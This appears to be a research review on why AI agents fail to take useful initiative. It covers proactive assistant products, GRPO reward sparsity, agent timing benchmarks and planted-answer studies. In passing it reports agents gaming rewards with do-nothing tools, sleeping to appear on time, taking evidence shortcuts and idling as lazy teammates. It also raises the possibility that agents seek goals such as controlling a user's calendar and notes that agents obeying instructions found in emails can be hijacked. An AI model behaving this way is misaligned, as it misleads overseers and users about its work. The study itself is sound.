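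Liu and colleagues propose a faster first stage. They trained a small program that represents the user's activity as a network linking events to the files, applications and websites involved. It estimates the probability that the current event warrants help and runs the language model only if this is at least 50 per cent. The program takes about 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Alternatives that used a language model for the same decision took between 4 and 353 times as long.

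The saving comes with a risk, because the language model never receives an event that the small program wrongly rejects. The combined systems kept recall at 96 per cent or above on ProactiveBench, but help was appropriate for most events in that benchmark. An inbox full of newsletters would be a harder test, because the program would have to reject nearly every email and still pass on the organiser's.

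Agents therefore wait for requests partly because of cost. Without a request as evidence that somebody wants the model to run, the developer has to pay for the model to check often whether there is anything to do. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company limited its proactive agents to Pro subscribers at first partly because they use a lot of computing power. OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December 2026 and credited improvements in efficiency.

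### Dots, Muse and Claude Duet

In autumn 2026, several companies were selling assistants that don't wait for a request. OpenAI had tried the idea in 2025 with Pulse, a preview that suggested things a user might find relevant. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* calls it a first step from answering questions towards a proactive assistant, and warns that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has already finished. In that case, the harness called the model and the model found a real project, but the help came too late.

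OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, go much further. *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps to it and defines what it may do alone. It has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, watch ongoing work and either suggest or complete the next step. "Always-on" describes the harness, because the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, still computes only when something calls it.

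OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of dots acting before anyone asks. A dot might detect an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The television example covers all three levels of intervention depth, because the dot prepares by reading the policy, suggests the refund, and executes it only with permission. In late October, OpenAI also began letting dots send the first text message to some users in the United States.

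According to Siegler, Meta's rival assistant, Muse, has a feed that helps people who don't know what to ask for, and it was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch. Siegler writes that assistants of this kind watch a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, work out what to mention and sometimes suggest actions they could take.

Anthropic followed on 21 October with *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), which presents Duet as an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. The company also opened a waiting list for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. *Claude Duet* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, reports that Duet watches connected apps in the background and alerts the user when a decision or action is due. Two days after the announcement, the consultancy noted that Anthropic had not yet described in detail what triggers an alert.

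Early reviews were favourable. Ortiz, previously a sceptic, set up a dot on a phone, typed nothing else and was "honestly amazed" by the observations it began to send. Siegler thought both Muse and dots struck a good balance between helping and annoying users. These reviews are better evidence of how often the assistants raise false alarms than of how often they miss opportunities, because a user sees every unwanted notification but may never learn about a problem the assistant overlooked.

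### Restraint by design

Some of the restraint in these products is deliberate. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a setting called "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks before it reads information from an app or changes anything. With this setting, the travel assistant couldn't open the organiser's email until the user approved, so it couldn't know beforehand whether the email was worth asking about. Another setting lets it read without asking, so it could find the clash by itself. Initiative therefore depends on permission to read at least as much as on permission to act.

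OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two further controls. Users set their preferences in Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Keverenge reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. In Enterprise and Edu accounts, administrators must switch on event-triggered tasks before members can create them.

There is a good reason to hold unrequested actions to a higher standard. Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, B the benefit if they do and L the loss if they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing only when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

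p > L / (B + L)

Suppose reaching the meeting on time is worth 100 points. Saving the details of an earlier train loses perhaps 1 point if the user doesn't want them, so the assistant needs to be only about 1 per cent sure that the user does. Buying an unwanted non-refundable ticket might lose 150 points, so it would need to be 60 per cent sure. A clear request usually makes the assistant nearly certain. Without one, it has to infer what the user wants from emails and past behaviour, and it can become more certain by asking for approval before the expensive step. However favourable these sums are, the assistant also needs authority to act.

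Waiting for approval can also make an agent act too late. OpenAI warns that an action needing approval may pause a scheduled task, and tells users whose task has stopped responding to look for a pending approval. If the earlier train sells out in the meantime, the user is still late, even though the assistant noticed the problem and chose a sensible action. The outcome is the same as if the assistant had never read the email. Anyone who counts missed opportunities in a real product should therefore record what the agent had permission to do. Otherwise, they will mistake the effects of the developer's caution and the user's slow reply for errors by the model.

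### Can an agent control how long it works?

Even when a trigger starts a run, the agent usually decides when to end it. An agent that acts on its own also has to allow time for its work and judge how long it has already spent. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested these skills on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including coding, computer use, web research and difficult exam questions.

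Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits and added one instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for a full stated period. Each agent did each task three times, with a different period each time, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks, the periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours. A timer that the agent could neither see nor change measured each run. A run counted as on time if its length was within 5 per cent of the requested period.

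| Agent | On time (%) | Early (%) | Late (%) | Typical error (factor) | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4 | 55 | 41 | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39 | 13 | 48 | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63 | 3 | 34 | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

A typical error of 2.86 means a run lasted nearly three times as long as the requested time or about a third as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, so it ran over when the requested time was short and stopped early when it was long. The requested time affected its run length more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

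To test whether the harness was responsible, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. They measured responsiveness as a slope, which is 1 if running time grows in proportion to the request and 0 if it doesn't change. Astra's slope was about 0.7 higher than Fable's in either harness, while changing the harness moved each model's slope by only about 0.15. So for this skill at least, the model matters far more than the harness.

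An agent can be on time without having used the time. In 158 Astra runs with records clear enough to classify, the agent rechecked earlier work in 74, and in 14 it explicitly slept after appearing to finish. The agent often had little to do in the extra time, and for nearly two thirds of tasks the score was the same after the longest period as after the shortest. On one computer-use task, however, Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for 60.

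Sleeping is a poor response to an instruction to keep working, but a proactive agent needs to be able to sleep. For example, an assistant that finds an earlier train but waits until the user's break to mention it has to set a timer or sleep until then. Astra's ability to stop close to a chosen time could help with this, although AgentTime didn't test whether Astra can choose a good time itself.

Sol and Astra were worse at predicting how long a task would take them than at working for a stated period. Typical forecasts were wrong by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable, and most were too high. An assistant that expects a five-minute train search to take 15 minutes might give up on a trip it could have saved. Judging afterwards how long a task had taken was much easier, as long as the session record contained timestamps and other clues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko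 removed them, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents' estimates were almost exact, so a harness can fix this weakness by supplying a clock.

The agents in AgentTime had a task and a stated duration, so it doesn't test initiative. It also covers only three agents and one wording of the instruction, with a single run for most combinations of task and duration.

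### What remains after the agent wakes

In both ProactiveBench and HALO, the researchers called the models and invited them to act, but most models still made many errors, so the lack of a trigger is not the whole explanation.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps separate the effect of when a model is called from the effect of what it is given. Their complete system, which combines the small program with a new prompt and a list of relevant files, raised F1 by an average of 16.7 points across 14 models. They then kept the prompt and the list but called the language model at every event. Using the small program to decide when to call the model added only 3.2 points on average, so most of the improvement came from the prompt and the list. ProactiveBench probably understates the value of a good trigger, because it has few events at which an agent should stay silent and therefore few unnecessary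 calls for a trigger to prevent.

Request-and-reply design fully explains why an assistant never starts when its harness never calls it, and the products of 2026 show that developers can remove this cause if they are willing to pay for the checks. Request-and-reply training may explain some of the remaining idleness, and perhaps some of the eagerness. Neither explains why an agent reads the right files but misunderstands the problem, or understands the problem but speaks an hour too early. Even if the organiser's email wakes the travel assistant, the message is about a meeting and doesn't mention trains, so the model still has to infer that it should look for the ticket.

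## Sparse reward as a cause

An assistant that wakes at the right moment may still not check a ticket, perhaps because training rarely rewarded such checks. If reward is sparse and a useful unrequested action takes several steps that earn nothing by themselves, the model may almost never complete them all during training, leaving it few or no successes to learn from. This would explain why a passive model stays passive, but not why a model becomes more passive during training, which requires an additional cause, such as a small penalty for failed attempts.

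### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, describe the usual formal setting. Each step of a rollout is one round of reasoning followed by an action, and the reward r is zero until the last step, T, where it is either 0 or 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward R for the rollout is just the final reward:

R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T = r_T, which is 0 or 1

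GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training method, turns these totals into training signals by comparing them. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i gets a score, known as its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every step in the rollout gets the same advantage, so credit assignment is crude.

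Suppose the assistant attempts the practice version of the moved meeting 16 times and saves the trip once. The mean reward is 1/16, the successful attempt scores about +3.87, and each failed attempt scores about −0.26. A single success therefore has a strong effect on the model. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the group has no effect.

### When almost every attempt fails

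Suppose saving the trip takes four choices that bring no reward on their own: looking up the ticket, working out that the train now arrives too late, searching for an earlier one, and warning the user before the seats sell out. If the assistant makes each choice with probability 0.1, it saves the trip in an average of one rollout in 10,000.

The chance that a group of K rollouts contains no success is (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this expression to show how often GRPO has nothing to work with. For groups of 16, it gives these figures:

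| Unrewarded choices needed | Rollouts that succeed | Groups of 16 with at least one success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 81.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.16 |

With four choices, about 99.8 per cent of groups contain no success, so the model can't learn from them how to save the trip. The developer would have to run about 625 groups, on average, to see one success. But if the assistant initially made each choice half the time, 64 per cent of groups would contain a success. A reward that is far too sparse for one model can therefore be adequate for a better one.

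Groups without a signal are a real problem in training. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was trained on 200 programming problems. Of its responses, 83 per cent earned zero, including some that were partly correct. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 5 per cent of groups of 16 would have failed completely, but the share can be higher when failures cluster on hard problems. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that most groups carried no signal early in training on a small sparse-reward task, even with 32 attempts per group. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, plain GRPO learned the easy problems readily but made no progress on the hard ones.

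None of these experiments tests initiative, but the same calculation applies to any rare success. The calculation predicts that the model won't change, however it behaved at the start. A model that interrupts too often at first would keep doing so if every rollout in its groups earned the same reward. Sparse reward is therefore compatible with the overeager models in HALO and ProactiveBench, but it doesn't explain why they are overeager.

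Equal penalties have the same effect as equal zeros. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a question-answering run in which every rollout broke the required format and received the minimum score of −2. The standard deviation of the scores fell to zero, so every advantage was zero, and training stopped correcting the model even though the model was producing garbled text.

The same would happen to an assistant that waited in all 16 rollouts. Even a heavy penalty for letting the user miss the meeting wouldn't discourage waiting, because no rollout in the group would score any higher. The penalty can have an effect only if the assistant does something different in at least one rollout.

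One way to get a different rollout is to give the model a hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* shows that replacing some unhinted attempts with hinted ones makes at least one success more likely if and only if the hinted attempts succeed more often. If eight attempts each have the usual 1-in-10,000 chance of success and eight hinted ones each have a 5 per cent chance, the group has a 34 per cent chance of containing a success, compared with 0.16 per cent for 16 unhinted attempts. If a small hint is enough, the model probably could already help but rarely did.

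### How a small cost can favour waiting

Unrequested help usually costs something, and a developer may subtract points when the assistant interrupts the simulated user. Suppose one rollout makes a failed attempt that costs c points, while the other 15 wait and score zero. The mean is −c/16, the attempt is 15c/16 below it, and the standard deviation is c√15/16. Ignoring ε, the attempt's score is:

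A = −(15c/16) / (c√15/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.87

The size of the penalty cancels out, so losing a hundredth of a point has the same effect as losing a whole point. (This holds only while the penalty is well above ε, and software that uses the sample standard deviation gives −3.75 instead.) Each rollout that waited scores about +0.26, so training makes waiting more likely even though waiting achieved nothing.

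This can discourage a worthwhile action. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in ten, earns 1 point when it does, and loses 0.01 points either way. Attempts then average 0.09 points, and waiting earns 0. But when attempts are rare, most groups that contain an attempt contain only one. GRPO scores the attempt −3.87 in nine out of ten of those groups and +3.87 in the tenth, for an average of about −3.1. In such groups, GRPO encourages the attempt only if it succeeds more than half the time.

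If GRPO subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the same attempt would score about +0.08 on average, and training would encourage it. So the rarity of success is only part of the problem here, because dividing by the standard deviation also makes a tiny loss count as much as a large gain.

*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a similar case in an agent that makes slide presentations. After GRPO training, the agent settled on using a slide-review tool, which reported success whatever state the slides were in and earned 0.01 points per step. The tools that did productive work could fail and lose points. Training compared rollouts in pairs, so the two rollouts always received equal and opposite scores, however small the difference in their rewards. The paper gives this as one explanation for the agent's behaviour.

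The slide agent received rewards throughout its work, so sparse reward wasn't the cause. Its behaviour suggests that risk can be enough to make an agent prefer a harmless routine. The travel assistant's routine might be rereading the inbox. The agents in *Read and Ignore* spent much of their time rereading files, but nobody has shown that they learned this habit from their rewards.

A model that is already confident about waiting also tends to change slowly. Wang and colleagues show that the average squared size of an update, measured at the model's output scores, is larger when the model is less certain. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, their formula comes to:

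1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is 0.5 if the assistant is equally likely to wait or act, but only 0.02 if it waits 99 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues strengthened updates for confident steps, weakened them for uncertain ones, and added a bonus for steps that lead to clearer situations. Their agents did better than agents trained with plain GRPO at online shopping, household tasks and web research, even though the tasks still gave a reward only at the end. Some of the difficulty people blame on sparse reward may therefore come from how the training method uses the reward.

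### Essential steps that earn nothing

How often rewards occur is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) demonstrates this with a small maze that has 101 moves, three of which earn a reward. Disabling up to four unrewarded moves slightly increased the proportion of moves that earn a reward, but agents moving at random reached the exit less often.

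Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that it matters more whether the reward covers the steps that every successful attempt must take. They represent a task as a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are moves. A bottleneck is the smallest set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. It has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of those arrows earns a reward. In the moved-meeting example, comparing the new time with the ticket is a bottleneck of this kind, because the assistant can't find the clash without it.

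Researchers tested the idea in a cooperative grid game where agents must block laser beams so that their teammates can get past. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns a point, dying loses one, and getting past a laser earns nothing. Two learning methods designed to find subgoals on their own did no better than a simpler method, and none of the methods learned to complete the game. When the researchers added a reward for crossing the lasers, the subgoal methods learned to complete it. On another map, they delayed this extra reward by up to four steps without changing the number of rewards, and the agents did worse as the delay grew.

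An assistant's task can have the same structure, but these results probably overstate the difficulty for a language model. The agents in the grid game began by moving at random and had to discover what lasers do. A language model has already learned that a moved meeting can clash with a train, so it is much more likely to take the unrewarded step without help. The effect of a four-step delay in a grid is also weak evidence about an assistant whose steps involve reading emails and searching for trains.

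*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) provides evidence from a language-model agent that researches difficult questions on the web. When the agent was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for the final outcome, it made slightly more tool calls at first, then fewer and fewer. It began to answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. It also cited fewer web pages than a version trained only to imitate examples. A version also rewarded for meeting detailed criteria and citing evidence gathered more evidence than either of the others.

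This case is closer to the unchecked ticket, because the agent stopped doing useful work that earned no reward of its own. But the agent was answering a request, and it took shortcuts because they often earned the final reward. If that reward had been too rare to learn from, training couldn't have taught it the shortcuts. An assistant might stop checking tickets for a similar reason, since most emails don't affect the user's travel and skipping the check would usually earn the same reward.

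More frequent rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a text-based cooking game. The game rewards chopping a tomato but not reading the recipe or picking up the knife. To fill these gaps, the researchers had a language model review each attempt and judge whether each action was useful.

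Frequent rewards for the wrong actions can keep an agent busy without making it much more useful. The model rated checking the inventory, the list of items the agent is carrying, as good in 81 per cent of cases, and an agent trained on these judgements spent 24 per cent of its actions checking its inventory. With Llama 3 8B on the validation games, the extra rewards raised the success rate only from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent. The rate reached 34.7 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the model for judgements that matched the agent's real progress.

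### Lazy agents

Teams of agents can show a kind of passivity that researchers call the lazy agent problem, in which one agent does most of the work and another contributes almost nothing. It can arise when the team shares a single reward, because an agent that does nothing earns as much as its hard-working teammate, and an agent that experiments may lower the reward for both.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the problem in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems with two agents. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions. One plans and checks progress, and the other does the calculations. They take turns and share a reward for the final answer.

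Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by hiding its contribution from the model and recording how much the next output changed. The calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. The agent often left its turn blank, or summarised and copied what the planner had written. The system's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after it. A prompt discouraging trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent but didn't fully restore the agent's influence.

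Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the way multi-turn GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns. If two rollouts start the same way and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short rollout and 1/6 in the long one. If the two are otherwise alike, training reinforces the choice that led to the short rollout three times as strongly. Early in training, rollouts in which one agent was lazy had fewer turns, so this bias favored them.

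The argument is weaker for failed rollouts. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises a short failure less than a long one, but their theorem implies the opposite, because the short rollout again gets the larger update. The bias should therefore favour short successes and discourage short failures. If reward is sparse and most rollouts fail, it may not favour laziness.

Removing the division helped only somewhat. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded turns that influenced later ones and taught the calculating agent to discard its work and start again when that was useful. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the complete method averaged 58.4 per cent across seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO.

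A single assistant has no other agent to do its work, though the user may do it instead. If the simulated user notices the clash in 70 per cent of rollouts, waiting will often earn the full reward. But acting should still score better on average, which gives GRPO some signal to reinforce it.

The bias towards fewer turns applies more directly to a single assistant. A training method that divides by the number of turns gives more weight to short successful rollouts, and checking the ticket takes extra turns. We don't know how many companies train their assistants this way.

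### Rare rewards and missing rewards

A developer can deal with a rare reward by running more rollouts. If one rollout in 10,000 succeeds, a million will produce about 100 successes. But running more rollouts won't provide any signal about a useful action that training never scores.

This happens when training rewards only the task that somebody requested. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how a reward based only on the final answer affects an agent's use of tools:

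Δ = E[R | s, call] − E[R | s, abstain]

Δ is the average final reward if the agent calls a tool in situation s, minus the average if it doesn't. Training makes the call more likely when Δ is positive.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's emails, and the reward depends on the quality of the summary. Looking up the train ticket doesn't improve the summary, so Δ is zero at best, and negative if the search takes up time or space that the summary needs. The assistant may earn a high reward in every rollout and still learn nothing about checking tickets, or learn not to check them.

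In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of intervention timing, Tao An argues that the missing reward is a problem for the whole field. Mobile-health researchers can already train systems to choose when to intervene. They randomise whether the system acts at each decision point and measure a validated outcome soon afterwards, such as how much a person walks in the half hour after a prompt to exercise. Tao An argues that open-world assistance has no comparable outcome, and so no shared, validated reward for training proactive agents.

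Such an outcome is hard to find. If the assistant warns the user about the train, nobody can observe whether the user would have noticed the clash anyway. If it says nothing and the user arrives late, the software may have no record of the consequences. The help that matters in an ordinary day also varies a great deal, while an exercise app has one main aim.

Developers can still train agents on substitute rewards, such as whether the user accepts a suggestion or a model judge approves of it, but these rewards don't establish that the agent helped. A user may accept a pointless suggestion out of politeness, or dismiss a useful warning after reading it.

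Researchers have begun to check parts of the reward against people's judgements. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) compares the timing of a contribution to a group chat with participants' preferences, and *FLUID* (2026) uses a human study to validate the periods in which it counts help as timely. Both address when people want help, which is easier to establish than whether the help later made a difference.

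The remedy depends on whether the reward for initiative is sparse or missing. If initiative earns a reward but hardly ever succeeds in training, more rollouts, hints or intermediate rewards may help. If the reward covers only requested work, the developer must first decide what good unrequested help is and how to recognise it. Outsiders usually can't tell which problem a company's assistant has, but a missing reward seems more likely if developers trained the model mainly on requested tasks.

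### Why sparse reward can also produce persistent agents

Sparse reward does not always make agents passive, since agents rewarded only at the end of a task can still carry out long, active searches. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that search agents can perform very well with simple rewards for only the final outcome, once GRPO training is stable. The paper also warns that agents may learn to exploit intermediate rewards without doing the task.

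This is a strong objection to the claim that sparse reward is enough to cause passivity, but requested tasks differ from unrequested help in how inaction should be rewarded. An agent that does nothing when asked for an answer always gets zero reward, so waiting is never a good strategy. Silence is often correct when nobody has asked for anything, and a sensible reward has to give credit for it.

If training gave 1 point for each correct decision, an assistant that ignored all 200 emails in the earlier example would still earn 180 points. This reward isn't sparse, yet permanent silence would score well. An agent trained on both requested tasks and a reward like this could become persistent when asked and passive otherwise. The cause would be that real needs are rare and every correct decision counts equally.

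Some writers on AI safety see the opposite danger, that sparse and distant rewards make models more goal-driven. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* makes the related argument that dense rewards constrain a model more, which leaves fewer unwanted goals it could acquire. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every word, so a goal that distorted its predictions would quickly show up as errors.

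A reward that comes only at the end constrains an agent less. Many different plans and underlying goals can get the user to the meeting on time. The agent might want to help the user, earn the reward, or keep control of the user's calendar. Training that rewards only the user's arrival doesn't distinguish between these goals, and it reinforces whatever the agent did along the way to make success more likely.

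The argument gives a reason to expect some agents trained with sparse rewards to pursue goals persistently, perhaps in ways their developers didn't choose. It doesn't contradict the calculation about failed groups, because it applies only when an agent succeeds often enough for training to reinforce something.

A more goal-driven model also wouldn't necessarily be a more proactive assistant. It might pursue a requested task for hours and ignore the train ticket because the ticket is unrelated to that task. It might also take the initiative for its own ends, which would be worse for the user than passivity. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often either happens, but it is a reason for developers to be careful about using a distant reward to make an assistant more active.

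### An experiment to isolate sparsity

To test whether sparse reward causes passivity, researchers would need to change only when the reward arrives. They could train copies of one model in the same simulated inbox, with the same number of rollouts and the same penalties for interruptions. One copy would get its reward only at the end, while another would also get credit for useful steps such as checking the ticket. The inbox would need to include many emails that call for no action, so that an agent couldn't do well by interrupting constantly.

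The intermediate rewards must not change which behaviour is best overall. Molinghen and Lenaerts used a technique called potential-based reward shaping for this purpose. In its standard form, it gives each situation s a value φ(s) for how close it is to success, and adds the change in that value to the reward r:

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation and s₀ is the starting one. If γ is 1 and φ is zero whenever a rollout ends, the extra rewards add up to −φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't gain anything by repeatedly checking the ticket.

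If all the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same situation, the extra rewards add the same amount to each total, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. The shaped and unshaped versions would then produce identical training signals. To test the effect of earlier rewards, researchers would need a version of GRPO that scores individual steps.

Researchers should also vary the number of unrewarded choices a task requires. If sparsity is the cause, earlier rewards should reduce missed opportunities only slightly when the task needs one such choice and much more when it needs four, without increasing false alarms. Another pair of copies of the agent could train without any penalty for failed attempts, which would show how much of the passivity comes from risk. If the agents still waited with early rewards and no penalties, sparse reward would be a poor explanation.

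*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a partial version of this experiment with an agent that proposes actions during customer-service conversations. For three of four types of reward, giving rewards at each turn led to better timing scores than averaging them over a whole dialogue. But the study used only 100 training dialogues, and two of the whole-dialogue runs ended early because the computer ran out of memory. The whole-dialogue reward was also an average of detailed feedback, which gives the agent much more information than a single 0 or 1 at the end. The result suggests that earlier feedback improves timing, but it does not show whether sparse reward makes agents passive.

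## Weak planning and exploration as a cause

An agent with a trigger, permission and suitable training can still fail to act at the right time because it plans badly. It may keep to its first plan after finding something that should change that plan. Or its plan may leave out events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a train selling out.

Three failures would each make the user late for the rescheduled meeting. The assistant may never look at the ticket. It may open the ticket, see the 10:30 arrival and carry on sorting the inbox. Or it may work out that the user needs an earlier train but wait until the seats are gone. More searching would help only in the first case, so it matters which failure is common.

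### Agents that stop looking

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents keep looking while their surroundings change. The agent must collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the squares around it, and sees some of those wrongly, but it can spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. Conditions shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent somewhere else every 50 steps.

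GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models gathered information in the first few steps and then almost stopped, even though the game kept changing. Some failed to adjust after a shift. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on both the smallest grid (50 per cent) and the largest (38 per cent). But looking uses energy in this game, so an agent that stops looking may be sensibly saving energy. The assistant in the train example faces a similar choice because each check costs money.

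Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current agents explore by chance. By their definition, a curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions and picks the action it is likely to learn the most from. It then corrects its predictions and retains what it learned after the original text has left the model's context window (the text it can read at once). For example, they would call an agent studying a new material curious if it ran the experiment that best distinguished between its hypotheses, but not if it tested a varied list of them in any order.

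This is a position paper without experiments, and much of its argument depends on a model's weights staying fixed while it is in use. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model can do some equivalent learning within its context. Handling the moved meeting hardly requires such learning, so their account is more useful for explaining why the assistant might not open the ticket, since the assistant has no reason to expect to learn anything from it.

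### Answers planted in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete answer to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. They then recorded separately whether the agent saw the answer and whether it did anything with it.

They did this in three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs done by typing commands, SWE-Bench Verified on repairs to real software, and AppWorld on everyday errands in simulated apps for email, notes and calendars. In the first two, they left a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the list that appears when the agent asks for help, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

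Each model attempted each task ten times. An agent counted as having seen the answer if the output of one of its commands included the file or the note. It counted as having used the answer if any of its commands referred to it, so just reading the file was enough to count.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used (%) | SWE-Bench Verified: saw / used (%) | AppWorld: saw / used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
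| GPT-OSS-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning (fine-tuned on terminal tasks) | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The gap is widest in AppWorld, where GPT-OSS-120b saw the note in 97.54 per cent of runs but called the command in only 0.53 per cent. Failure to look matters in the table only for GLM-4.7's runs on SWE-Bench Verified, where the model missed the file almost half the time.

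Even these rates may overstate how often agents benefited. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-OSS-120b used the answer in 17 per cent of runs, but its success rate rose only from 45.9 to 46.9 per cent. If those runs would otherwise have failed as often as the rest, following the answer should have added about 9 points. Many agents probably opened the file and then continued with their own fix. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose more, from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent.

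A more obvious file name didn't help. In one SWE-Bench test, GPT-OSS-120b used the file in 7.0 per cent of runs when it was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md", compared with 8.4 per cent when it was named "SOLUTION.sh".

### What changed the rate

More reasoning made a large difference on two of the benchmarks. When Engländer and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its use of the answer on Terminal-Bench rose from 11 to 37 per cent. Use also rose from 18 to 46 per cent among runs where it saw the file containing the answer, so seeing the file more often doesn't fully explain the increase. In AppWorld, use stayed close to zero at every reasoning setting.

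Instructions helped too. With a basic prompt, the model used the answer in 23 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore before starting raised this to 29 per cent, and telling it to investigate every file it found raised it to 37 per cent. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from runs with that last instruction, so GPT-OSS-120b had been told to investigate the files it found and still ignored the answer in more than half of the runs where it saw it.

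Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench Verified, adding a file editor to the command line cut GPT-OSS-120b's use of the answer from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent in one harness and from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing instead of examining its surroundings. The editor made agents less curious but more successful, so the paper's conclusion that the settings that favour curiosity also give the best results on the ordinary benchmarks holds for its prompts but not for its tools.

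Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to reduce curiosity as well. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader mix of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained copy solved more tasks at the first attempt (44 against 35 per cent) but used the planted answer less often (3.7 against 6.3 per cent). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more tasks.

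Engländer and colleagues suggest that this happens because training examples show experts whose tools return what they expected. A model trained on such examples practices seeking particular information, but not noticing something it wasn't looking for. The explanation is plausible, but they tried three ways of training the habit, including one that removed files during a task and later restored them, and none raised the rate.

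Asking the agent a question at the right moment had a larger effect. When the agent first saw the file, the researchers inserted a message asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37 to 53 per cent. A developer can't copy this directly, because the researchers knew when the agent had made the important discovery. A harness would have to ask after every step, which would make the agent more expensive to run and might encourage it to chase irrelevant details.

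### Could ignoring the answer be proper caution?

An agent can have good reasons not to run a script of unknown origin. The script could be wrong or malicious, and copying an answer might be cheating. An assistant that followed every instruction it found in an email would be easy to hijack. If the agents ignored the planted answers for such reasons, the low rates would be reassuring.

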